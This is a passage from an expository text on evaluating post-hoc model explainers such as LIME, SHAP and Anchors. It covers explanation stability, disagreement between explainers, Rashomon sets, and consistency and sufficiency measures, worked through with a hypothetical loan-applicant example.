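On Churn and Diabetes, the SHAP values were practically identical in every run because the sample was large for the problem. This stability depends partly on the settings, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that more sampling would eventually remove the variation altogether. DiCE, an explainer that works from randomly generated counterfactuals, did badly. On Churn, an explainer that returned random numbers did at least as well as DiCE in 96 per cent of cases.

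A group of features can be reliable even when the order within it is not. On Churn, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60 per cent of cases, but its top four were in only about 30 per cent. An auditor could reasonably report the six as a set without ranking them.

A low *k* can result from features having similar true importances, rather than from a poor explainer. When Conti and colleagues moved the true importances closer together in a test on artificial data, *k* fell. If two features matter almost equally, even an accurate explainer with a little noise will swap their order. Conti and colleagues also show that the distance can count two features as well separated even though neither ranks above the other. This happens when the features have the same average score but one varies far more than the other, so their curves overlap little.

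Rerun instability is a problem with the explainer and its settings. It reveals little about the model, except that the model's behaviour near this case may be hard to approximate. The usual remedy is a larger sample. Removing the randomness is easier, but agreement between reruns is then weaker evidence that the explanation is reliable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list a variant of LIME called DLIME that picks its copies with a deterministic clustering method, and they warn that it may miss subtle patterns. Fixing the random seed would also make all reruns identical, but the +40 that Ana might then get for her loan every time would be as arbitrary as before.

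### Moving to a similar case

To test similar-case stability, Dai and colleagues add a little random noise to every feature of an input, explain the altered inputs, and average the L1 distance between the new explanations and the original. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead find the input's nearest neighbours in the data and average the cosine similarity between the input's explanation and each neighbour's, a measure they call regularity. Because the neighbours are real cases, this method avoids testing the model on applicants who couldn't exist.

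Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, apply the cosine to text. They take all *N* pairs of texts with the same label, such as two positive film reviews, compute SHAP values for both texts, and average the similarity:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\bigl(S(x_1^{(i)}),\,S(x_2^{(i)})\bigr)$$

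*S(x)* is the list of SHAP values for text *x*, and ESS stands for explanation stability score. Sakib and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify short film reviews. Its score on test data was 0.110. When they replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the score fell to 0.095, a statistically significant drop. For RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, it fell from 0.200 to 0.179.

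Low scores aren't good evidence of unstable reasoning, though Sakib and colleagues interpret them that way. "A moving performance" and "I laughed throughout" are both positive but have no words in common, so their explanations ought to differ. The synonym test computes one score among the original texts and another among the altered texts, but never compares a text with its own paraphrase. A lower score therefore doesn't show that any particular explanation changed when its text did. Sakib and colleagues note that the score also reflects noise from the explainer, and they allowed SHAP only 100 evaluations per text.

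Comparing inputs that really are close solves the first problem, but a difference between their explanations can still be correct. Suppose two more applicants have full-size loans, Dina with four and a half years of credit history and Emil with five and a half. Their scores are almost the same, 55.5 and 54.5. The gradient for the loan is +4 for Dina and −4 for Emil, while the gradient for history is −10 for both. The cosine similarity between their explanations is only 0.72, and one applicant would read that debt helps and the other that it hurts.

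Both explanations are right, because in this model the effect of a loan changes sign at five years of history. Anyone who can query the model can confirm this by removing the loans, which lowers Dina's score to 51.5 and raises Emil's to 58.5. Real models can change more sharply, especially those built from decision trees, where a tiny difference in one feature can send a case down another branch.

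Dai and colleagues argue that when similar inputs get different explanations, it isn't credible that all of them are correct. That holds only if the model treats the inputs alike. Conti and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers object to this assumption and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, or in its internal representation of the input. Dina's and Emil's explanations would still count as inconsistent after dividing by the change in output, because their scores differ by only one point while the loan's effect reverses direction.

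When similar cases get different explanations, the cause can be the explainer or the model's local behaviour. Rerunning the explainer helps to tell which. If repeated explanations of Dina's application differ from each other as much as they differ from Emil's, sampling noise is enough to account for the gap. If they don't, the next step is to change the feature in question in both applications and see whether the model responds differently.

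Dai and colleagues also compared stability between groups of people, since a lender's explanations could be stable for men but erratic for women. Across 36 combinations of explainer, model and dataset, similar-case stability differed significantly between groups in five, and rerun stability in one. About two of 36 such tests would be significant by chance, so there is modest evidence that similar-case stability differs between groups and almost none that rerun stability does.

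### Trying another explainer

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at technology and financial companies in the United States. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The researchers called this the disagreement problem.

They also asked the interviewees what counts as a disagreement. Twenty-one cited differences in the set of top features, 19 in the features' signs, and 18 in the order of the top features. Sixteen also compared particular pairs of features, for example whether salary mattered more than credit score. Almost all the interviewees (24) thought the raw numbers were not comparable across methods.

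Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table below shows the result of each measure when comparing LIME with the gradient on the loan model, with both features included. The first four measures use each explanation's top *k* features by absolute size, and the last two use any set of features the user chooses.

| Measure | What it records | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
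| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | 1 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common with the same rank and sign | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 1 | 1 |

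Carla's sign agreement is zero even though the two explanations mean much the same thing. LIME gives her history −50 because having none lowers her score, while the gradient gives it +70 because having more would raise it. The measures can only show that the numbers differ, so someone who knows how each method works has to decide whether the explanations conflict.

High agreement between explainers can also mislead. One dataset in the study described defendants by seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Two random sets of five would share 3.6 features on average, for a feature agreement of 0.71.

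The study compared six explainers: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies by the distance between them. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For a neural network that classified defendants as high or low risk, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. On news articles, where each word is a feature, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

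Sampling noise can't explain much of this, because Krishna and colleagues had raised the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing. On tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed little with each other. This suggests that the methods disagree because they measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure how the output would respond to a small change. The gradient times the input also multiplies by the feature's value, and integrated gradients multiplies by the feature's distance from a baseline. If a lender's score were 20 + 30*h*, Ana's gradient for history would be 30 and her gradient times the input would be zero, because she has no history, and both numbers would be correct.

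On photographs, LIME and SHAP scored the same large regions of each picture and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The size of the areas being scored can therefore affect how much explainers seem to disagree.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations of the same prediction, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose SHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was one of the options, and the gradient times the input 7.0 per cent. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

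- One method was better in general, for instance because its theory was more rigorous or its paper more recent (33 per cent).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32 per cent).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

Choosing a method by intuition means judging explanations by their plausibility, which has the problems described above. Choosing one for its theory is more defensible, provided the theory fits the question. SHAP's axioms, for instance, don't make it a guide to what Ana should change.

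Krishna and colleagues report that 14 participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, which the paper calls arbitrary, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but nothing in their answers suggests an established procedure.

When explanation methods disagree, they may be measuring different quantities, so the choice of method is the first thing to examine. If they are supposed to measure the same quantity, at least one is wrong, and comparing them won't show which. Agreement between closely related methods doesn't prove much either. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear model to altered copies of the input, so copies that don't resemble any real case could mislead both in the same way.

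### Training a model until its explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to remove the conflict by changing the model. Normally a network learns by minimising a loss that measures its prediction errors. They added a penalty for disagreement between two explainers:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{disagreement}}$$

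The penalty shrinks as the correlation between the two explanations rises. It combines the correlation between their attributions with the correlation between their ranks, because one can be high while the other is low. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy. Training requires explainers whose output changes smoothly with the model, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the gradient and integrated gradients.

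With λ at 0.5, agreement on data the network hadn't seen rose considerably. On California Housing, a house-price dataset, the pairwise rank agreement between the two explainers in the penalty rose from 87 to 96 per cent. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which weren't used in training, it rose from 56 to 79 per cent.

The networks lost some accuracy in exchange, though less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity prices. They stayed more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets in the study. That comparison matters because anyone willing to accept a linear model's accuracy could use one and read its weights directly.

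Explainers could also agree because they had all become uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features unrelated to the answer and counted how often one appeared among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8 per cent of explanations after normal training and 9.1 per cent after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. So the explanations still distinguished useful features from useless ones, but the test doesn't measure whether they ranked the useful ones correctly.

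Consensus training also made the networks behave more like linear models. Greater linearity alone doesn't explain the agreement, because another technique, weight decay, increased linearity about as much but barely improved consensus. This may be because, as in the 20 + 30*h* example, a method that multiplies by the feature's value gives different numbers from one that doesn't, even for a perfectly linear model.

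Schwarzschild and colleagues claim only that if explainers agree, it matters less which one a practitioner chooses. The technique doesn't show which explainer was right about the original network, because it replaces that network with another. A lender that used it would slightly change how it scores applicants so that its explanations conflicted less. This could be a sensible trade, but it would not explain earlier decisions any better. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test whether people make better judgements about networks trained this way.

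### Retraining the model

Different models can be equally accurate and rely on different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. The Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose loss *L* is within a tolerance ε of the best model *f*\*:

$$\{\,f : L(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L(f^*)\,\}$$

Suppose older people among the lender's past customers nearly always have longer credit histories. One model could use age and another could use length of credit history, and they would predict repayment about equally well. Faithful explanations of the two models would list different features.

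In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) examined such sets using metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering. When nobody can say what the correct output is, the tester can instead check relations that should hold between outputs. For example, if an explanation ranks one feature above another, a change to the higher-ranked feature should move the prediction more than a change to the lower-ranked one.

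Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best. For California Housing, which has eight features, 16 models qualified, all boosted trees. For Wine Quality, which has 11 chemical measurements of red wines and a quality rating, 27 models from two tree-based families qualified. The team explained 50 test cases with SHAP and LIME and checked five relations. The table shows how often each relation failed.

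| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than shifting the lowest-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature respond to it in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features each respond more to their own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few pairs |
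| Shifting a feature with almost no attribution changes little | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Responses to the top two features are in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were far better than random. The top-ranked feature usually mattered more than the bottom-ranked one, but the size of an attribution predicted the size of the response poorly. About three in ten of the features ranked as irrelevant still had a noticeable effect on the prediction or the explanation.

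Few pairs of models had different top features. With SHAP, they made up 10 per cent of pairs on housing and 12 per cent on wine. When the explanations differed, the models' responses usually didn't match them, and mismatches were about as common as with random attributions. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations in a Rashomon set often come from the explainer rather than the models.

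That conclusion may be too critical of SHAP. The test shifts each feature by a fixed amount and records the response, whereas a SHAP value compares a case with the average one. An accurate SHAP value can therefore fail the test. Two models may also have different top features only because the top two features are nearly tied in both. Spieker and colleagues caution that a shifted input may be unrealistic, and that a failed relation calls for investigation but doesn't prove the explainer wrong.

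LIME produced almost no disagreement. Its explanations had different top features in only 3 per cent of housing pairs, and on wine it ranked the same feature first for practically every model and test case. One measurement may dominate the wine ratings, or LIME may smooth away real differences between models because it replaces each one with a linear approximation. Spieker and colleagues leave the question open and advise against treating LIME's uniform explanations as proof that the models work alike.

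If equally accurate models have different explanations, and each is faithful to its model, the mistake is to draw conclusions about the world from any one of them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5 per cent of them treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data, such as which phone features customers prefer.

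Wang and colleagues tested the practice on simulated data, where they knew how each feature affected the outcome. High predictive accuracy was necessary for the explanations to recover the true effects, but not sufficient. Of the data properties they varied, correlation between features reduced the accuracy of the explanations most, which fits the case of age and credit history. Low agreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a useful warning that the explanations were less likely to match the true effects, especially the relative importance of features. Agreement between the models' predictions was much less informative. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

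Ana's explanation is still correct for the model that scored her. Her loan raised that score by 40 points, even though another model might have treated the loan differently. The lender can tell her this, but it can't say that debt makes newcomers more likely to repay unless it has evidence from outside the model.

### An explainer that gives everyone the same answer

An explainer could ignore both the model and the applicant and always return −1 for history and +2 for the loan. Its reruns would be identical, so the mean L1 distance and the variance would be zero, the cosine would be 1 and the top features would always overlap. All applicants would get the same explanation, whether or not they were similar. An explainer that returned one fixed list of scores for every film review would likewise have a perfect ESS of 1, compared with 0.11 for SHAP's explanations of BERT.

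The more elaborate measure of Conti and colleagues doesn't detect it either. Each feature's curve is a single spike and the two spikes never overlap, so the whole ranking counts as reliable. They point this out and warn that *k*-stability can't distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

Retraining doesn't help, because the explainer would return the same numbers for every model in a Rashomon set. This limits the warning sign that Wang and colleagues propose, since agreement across models is informative only if the explainer would have shown a difference had there been one. That is in doubt for LIME on the wine data. Comparing the fixed answer with SHAP or a gradient would often reveal a conflict but wouldn't show which explainer to trust. For Ana, the comparison would reveal no conflict, because her fixed explanation has the same signs and ranking as those from LIME, SHAP and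 the gradient.

Tuning for stability can push a real explainer towards behaving like this one. As shown earlier, widening LIME's neighbourhood far enough reduces the loan's coefficient to zero for Ana. It does the same for Ben and Carla, so similar-case stability for that feature is perfect, but the explanations no longer show the reversal that makes the model interesting. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos mention a variant called OptiLIME that treats the width as a trade-off between stability and a close fit to the model. Tuning on a stability score alone favours maximum stability, however poor the fit.

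## Do cases with the same explanation get the same prediction?

An explainer that gives everyone the same explanation is perfectly stable, but it fails when an auditor also checks the predictions, because people with the same explanation got different predictions. Dasgupta and colleagues based a measure of faithfulness on this observation. It requires only a collection of cases with their explanations and predictions, without annotators or altered inputs.

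### Consistency and sufficiency

Suppose a classifier names the biome in landscape photographs, and it labels one photograph "savannah" with the explanation "contains a zebra". For predictive consistency, it should give the same label to the other photographs that receive this explanation. For sufficiency, it should give that label to every photograph that contains a zebra, even one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

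An explainer can be consistent without being sufficient. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a zebra in a snowy zoo "tundra", and the explainer gives the explanation "contains snow". The explanation "contains zebra" is still perfectly consistent because the explainer didn't use it here, but it is no longer fully sufficient.

Dasgupta and colleagues define both as probabilities. Let μ be the distribution of inputs that the model meets in practice. The predictive consistency of the explanation of *x* is the chance that a random input *x′* with the same explanation also gets the same prediction:

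$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

For sufficiency, we must be able to tell whether an explanation applies to an input. *A(x′, π)* means that explanation π applies to *x′*, and this may depend only on the input, not on its true or predicted label. Then

$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;A(x',e(x))\bigr)$$

The global scores are the averages of these over all inputs.

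Global consistency also measures how well someone could guess the prediction from the explanation. Suppose a guesser sees an explanation but not the input, picks a random case with the same explanation, and repeats its prediction. The share of correct guesses equals the global consistency. If the lender approves nine in ten applicants who receive a particular explanation, this guesser is right about them 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Always guessing "approved" would be right 90 per cent of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the random guesser never makes more than twice as many errors as one who always picks the most common prediction for that explanation.

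### What follows for each explainer

Decision trees are the simplest case. An auditor can fit a tree to a model's predictions and explain each input by the conditions on its path to a leaf. Such an explanation applies to exactly the inputs that reach that leaf, so consistency and sufficiency are equal:

$$m^c=m^s=1-\sum_{\pi}\mu(C_\pi)\,G_\pi$$

Here *C_π* is the set of inputs in a leaf, and *G_π*, the Gini index, is the chance that two random inputs from that leaf get different predictions. If the model is the tree itself, both scores are 1.

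The sufficiency of an Anchors rule is its precision on real inputs, whereas the search for the rule measures precision on altered ones. Consistency covers only the inputs that received the rule as their explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues show how sufficiency and consistency differ on Adult, a set of 48,842 census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their model predicted a low income for a 38-year-old man with a high-school education who worked in farming or fishing. With a precision threshold of 0.5, his anchor was a single condition that capped education level. Anchors gave this rule to 2,364 test records, and the model predicted a low income for all of them, so its consistency was 1. But the rule applied to 7,438 records, of which only 7,049 had that prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.95 added two conditions. The longer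 rule had a sufficiency of 0.98 but was the explanation for only 53 records.

LIME does not guarantee that cases with the same explanation get the same prediction. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts one class when two features have the same sign and the other class when they don't. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) get different predictions, but LIME gave them the same explanation, 0.44 for the second feature and nothing for the first. The explanations matched because LIME explained whichever class the model had predicted, and near either point the prediction holds as long as the second feature stays positive. If LIME had reported support for the same class both times, one of the two values would have been negative, so this failure depends partly on a reporting convention.

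SHAP is perfectly consistent because SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline. Two inputs with identical SHAP values must therefore have identical predictions.

Gradients fail because inputs with different predictions can share a gradient. With a score of 20 + 30*h* and a threshold of 40, the lender would refuse applicants with no history and approve those with ten years, although the gradient is 30 for both groups. Dasgupta and colleagues say the explanation must also include the missing constant. Here, the constant would have to be each applicant's own score, since the 20 in the formula is the same for everyone.

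They don't assess the sufficiency of LIME, SHAP or gradients because it is unclear which inputs these explanations cover, a problem Ribeiro and colleagues had noticed in LIME. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the related point that a list of attributions isn't enough to predict an output from an input.

### Ten loan applicants

When nobody can prove how consistent an explainer is, an auditor has to estimate it from a sample. Let *N_π* be the number of sampled cases with explanation π, and *N_π,y* the number of those with prediction *y*. Dasgupta and colleagues use the estimator

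$$\widehat{M}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl(N_{e(x_i)}>1\bigr)\,\frac{N_{e(x_i),f(x_i)}-1}{N_{e(x_i)}-1}$$

For each case, the fraction is the share of other cases with the same explanation that also have the same prediction. Subtracting one from both counts excludes the case itself, since a case is not evidence for itself. A case with a unique explanation contributes zero.

Suppose a lender explains ten decisions. "Low income" explains four (three refusals and one approval), "long credit history" explains five (all approvals), and "recent default" explains one refusal.

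| Explanation and decision | Applicants | Others with this explanation who got the same decision | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, refused | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Low income, approved | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Long credit history, approved | 5 | 4 of 4 | 5 |
| Recent default, refused | 1 | no others | 0 |

The contributions add up to 7, so the estimate is 0.7. It is below 1 for two reasons. Applicants with the explanation "low income" got different decisions, which is real inconsistency. "Recent default" may be a good explanation, but only one applicant has it, so there is no other case to compare it with. Without that applicant, the average would be 0.78.

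The same formula estimates sufficiency if *N_π* counts everyone to whom the explanation applies. If two of the five applicants with long histories also have low incomes, "low income" applies to six people, three refused and three approved. Each of the four applicants who received it as an explanation then contributes 0.4, because two of the other five people have the same prediction. The total falls to 6.6 and the estimate to 0.66.

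### Explanations that never repeat

Dasgupta and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the estimator:

$$E\bigl[(\widehat{M}-m)^2\bigr]\le\frac{4}{n}+\Bigl(\sum_{\pi}p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2$$

Here *p(π)* is the share of inputs that receive explanation π, and *q(π)* is the share to which it applies. When measuring consistency, the two are equal. The first term accounts for random sampling error. With ten applicants, this term alone is 0.4, which allows a typical error of more than 0.6, so the 0.7 above only illustrates the arithmetic.

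The second term covers explanations that turn up once or not at all. Suppose an explainer uses 100 explanations equally often. In a sample of 1,000 cases, nearly all the explanations will repeat, so the second term is close to zero, and the typical error is at most about 0.06. With 10,000 equally common explanations, the same sample contains few repeats, and even a perfectly consistent explainer would score about 0.1 on average. This bias can only lower the estimate, so a low score may just be the result of too small a sample.

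The sample therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues describe this as compression. An explainer is easy to check if it uses few explanations for many inputs.

A larger sample doesn't help an auditor estimate consistency if no explanation ever repeats in it. To prove this, Dasgupta and colleagues imagine infinitely many inputs, half of them approved and half refused, and two explainers. One gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is trivially 1. The other pairs each approved input with a refused one and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample has no chance of containing both members of a pair, so the auditor sees a list of entirely different explanations from either explainer, and no calculation on that list can show whether the consistency is 1 or 0.5.

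An auditor who knows how an explainer works may still be able to prove its consistency, as with SHAP. Otherwise the auditor has to treat some different explanations as the same, either by rounding them or by matching any two that are close enough. The auditor also has to trust the reported explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* points out that the people who receive these explanations may have no reason to trust them.

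### How the estimates behave in practice

To test the estimator, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify 10,433 film reviews as positive or negative and compared four explainers that highlight words. Top Coefficient highlights the word with the largest weight in the model, whereas Anchors has no access to the weights. First Word always highlights the first word, and All Words highlights the entire review. The scores are averages over five samples of 1,000 reviews.

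| Explainer | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| First Word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All Words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Dasgupta and colleagues describe uniqueness as the fraction of test data with unique explanations, but their numbers make sense only if uniqueness is the number of different explanations divided by the number of reviews. If half of Top Coefficient's explanations had occurred only once, its consistency could not have exceeded 0.5.

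The first three explainers rank as one would hope, but the scores are harder to interpret because contradictions and rare words that never recur both lower them. All Words is the extreme case. Its consistency and sufficiency are both 1 by definition, since two identical reviews must get the same prediction, but it scored zero because no two reviews in the samples were identical.

Decision trees show how much data the estimator needs. Dasgupta and colleagues trained trees of different sizes on Adult and used each tree as its own explainer, so the right answer was always 1. With 64 leaves, very few samples were enough. With 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached 0.9 only after 4,300 samples. This is close to the theoretical prediction, an expected estimate of 0.88 with that many samples if all the leaves were equally common.

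Exact SHAP values almost never repeat, so Dasgupta and colleagues tried several ways of simplifying them for boosted-tree models on six datasets. Each cell below gives the estimated consistency, with the uniqueness in brackets.

| SHAP values kept as | Adult | Bank marketing | Forest cover | Heart disease | Avila (medieval handwriting) | Chess endgames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.02 (0.98) | 0.03 (0.97) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.00 (1.00) |
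| Two decimals | 0.11 (0.93) | 0.40 (0.65) | 0.03 (0.97) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| One decimal | 0.95 (0.08) | 0.93 (0.09) | 0.68 (0.36) | 0.48 (0.70) | 0.05 (0.97) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Signs only | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.49 (0.59) | 0.13 (0.89) | 0.02 (0.99) | 0.71 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.02) |
| Signs of the top five features | 0.89 (0.15) | 0.86 (0.17) | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.39 (0.75) | 0.58 (0.07) | 0.35 (0.06) |

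SHAP's true consistency is 1 on every dataset, yet on Adult the estimate ranges from 0.02 to 0.95 depending on the rounding. The uniqueness helps interpret low scores. Exact values score 0.02 on Adult because almost no explanations in the sample repeat. On chess, the 0.33 for explanations reduced to signs is a real failure, because these explanations repeat constantly and the direction of each feature's effect often doesn't determine which of 17 classes the model chose. Rounded values no longer add up to the prediction, so the proof that SHAP is consistent doesn't cover them, and the 0.95 describes only the rounded explanations.

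The scores also depend on the people in the sample. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test records into a group in which about 90 per cent had low incomes and another that was almost balanced. Anchors had the highest consistency in the first group (0.934) and SHAP in the second (0.885). Part of the difference between the groups comes from their composition. If the model's predictions followed the same proportions, an explainer that gave every case the same explanation would score 0.82 in the first group (0.9² + 0.1²) but only about 0.5 in the second, so a score of 0.93 is less impressive in the first group than it would be in the second. Dasgupta and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare explainers and treating their exact values as secondary.

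### Codes that look like reasons

The definition of consistency doesn't require an explanation to give a reason for the prediction. An explainer that printed "A" for every approval and "R" for every refusal would have a consistency of 1. A modest sample would be enough to confirm this, because the explainer has only two explanations and they would soon repeat. Exact SHAP values, by contrast, never repeat often enough to give a usable score.

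A code can also look like an ordinary explanation. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) describe an explainer for a model that distinguishes pneumonia from a cold. It highlights the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it isn't. Neither feature has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who knew the rule could read the diagnosis perfectly from which one was highlighted.

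Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found that explainers can learn such codes without anyone intending it. One published method, L2X, trains a selector and a predictor together, the same arrangement that Jacovi and Goldberg had worried about in text classifiers. When the selector was limited to a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor, which received only that pixel, was still right 96 per cent of the time. One pixel can't show a digit, but the selector had identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position. The paper also proves that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting one feature is enough to transmit the class.

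Training a new model on the selected features doesn't necessarily reveal that the selection encodes the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) notes that the new model can learn to infer the label from the positions of the removed features.

A version of this objection applies to SHAP's perfect score. The proof uses only the fact that the values add up to the prediction minus the baseline, not how that total is divided among the features. An explainer could split every person's total evenly, so that Ana's total of 5 became +2.5 for her history and +2.5 for her loan. It would be just as consistent as SHAP but would show nothing about which feature mattered. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about images, where anyone can rescale a completely flat map of attributions until it adds up to the model's response. SHAP values may well be informative, but their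 consistency isn't evidence that they are.

### What sufficiency adds

Sufficiency rules out the crudest codes, such as using "R" to mean "the lender refused". Whether an explanation applies to an input must not depend on the prediction, so the explanation has to describe something about the applicant, which "R" doesn't do.

Disguised codes describe the applicant, so an auditor can test them on other people. Suppose an explainer for the original loan model cites the applicant's credit history after a refusal and the applicant's existing debt after an approval. Carla's explanation is "no history". Ana and Ben both get "full-size loan", and applicants with ten years of history and no debt get "no loan". Applicants with the same explanation always get the same decision, so consistency is 1. But "no history" is also true of Ana, whom the lender approved, and "no loan" is true of Carla, whom it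 refused. Each of those two explanations has a sufficiency of 0.5, and the average sufficiency over the four groups is 0.75.

High sufficiency doesn't guarantee a good explanation. All Words is fully sufficient by definition, but it only repeats the input. A sufficient explanation can also name a feature the model never used, if that feature correlates with one it did use, as in the rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students.

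Puli and colleagues give a general definition of these codes. Suppose an explanation selects the features *v*, whose values are *a*, and let *E_v* = 1 record that the explainer selected exactly those features. The explanation encodes the label *y* if the selection itself carries extra information about *y*:

$$\Pr(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\;\neq\;\Pr(y\mid x_v=a)$$

If *y* is the model's prediction, the left side determines consistency and the right side determines sufficiency, so a gap between the two scores for the same explanation is a sign of encoding. The one-condition anchor on Adult has a consistency of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.95, so by this standard it encodes a little.

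Encoding can occur even when an explanation shows only relevant features. Jethani and colleagues describe patients with chest pain who take a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the relevant image omits the troponin result, which determined which image was relevant.

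Suppose each of the three results is good or bad half the time, independently of the others, and the model always follows the image that the blood test points to. The explanation "bad heart scan" then appears only when the blood test result is bad, and the prediction is always high risk, so consistency is 1. Among all patients with a bad heart scan, the model predicts high risk for only 75 per cent, because it follows the X-ray instead for half of them, and half of those X-rays are good. Sufficiency is therefore 0.75, which shows that the explanation leaves something out.

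Even so, this incomplete explanation has a higher sufficiency than any honest explanation limited to one feature. Always showing the heart scan gives 0.625, and always showing the blood test gives 0.5. Puli and colleagues prove a similar result for EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues designed to catch codes. EVAL-X scores how well the selected values predict the label without using the fact that the explainer selected them. The explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but when explanations must be short, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't.

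Puli and colleagues therefore propose another score, STRIPE-X, and prove that it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. This standard is severe, since it would rank the blood test, which predicts nothing on its own, above the relevant image. They used STRIPE-X to score explanations that a language model wrote for film reviews, and found that these encoded the sentiment even when the prompt told the model not to.

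### AXE: predicting from the named features

Dasgupta and colleagues can't compute sufficiency for LIME or SHAP because attributions don't specify where they apply. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid the problem by ignoring the numbers and keeping only the features that an explanation ranks highest. They call their method AXE (ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation). It works as follows:

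1. For each case, take the *n* features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
2. Find the *k* cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from the model's outputs for these neighbours.
4. Report the share of cases for which this prediction is right.

If an explanation has picked out the features that matter, cases that are alike in those features should get the same output. With *n* = 1, AXE compares applicants only on the feature that LIME ranks first. For Ana, that feature is loan size. The lender approved all the other applicants with full-size loans, so AXE correctly predicts her approval. For Carla, LIME ranks history first. The lender approved half of the applicants without a history, so AXE can do no better than chance.

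AXE is close to an estimate of sufficiency, with "has similar values on these features" as the explanation. It can therefore be used even when no two cases received the same attributions. It also uses only real cases. Rawal and colleagues object to tests that alter the important features and check whether the prediction changes, partly because such tests favour explainers built on the same idea. They show that for one common test of this kind, LIME's explanation is by definition the best possible.

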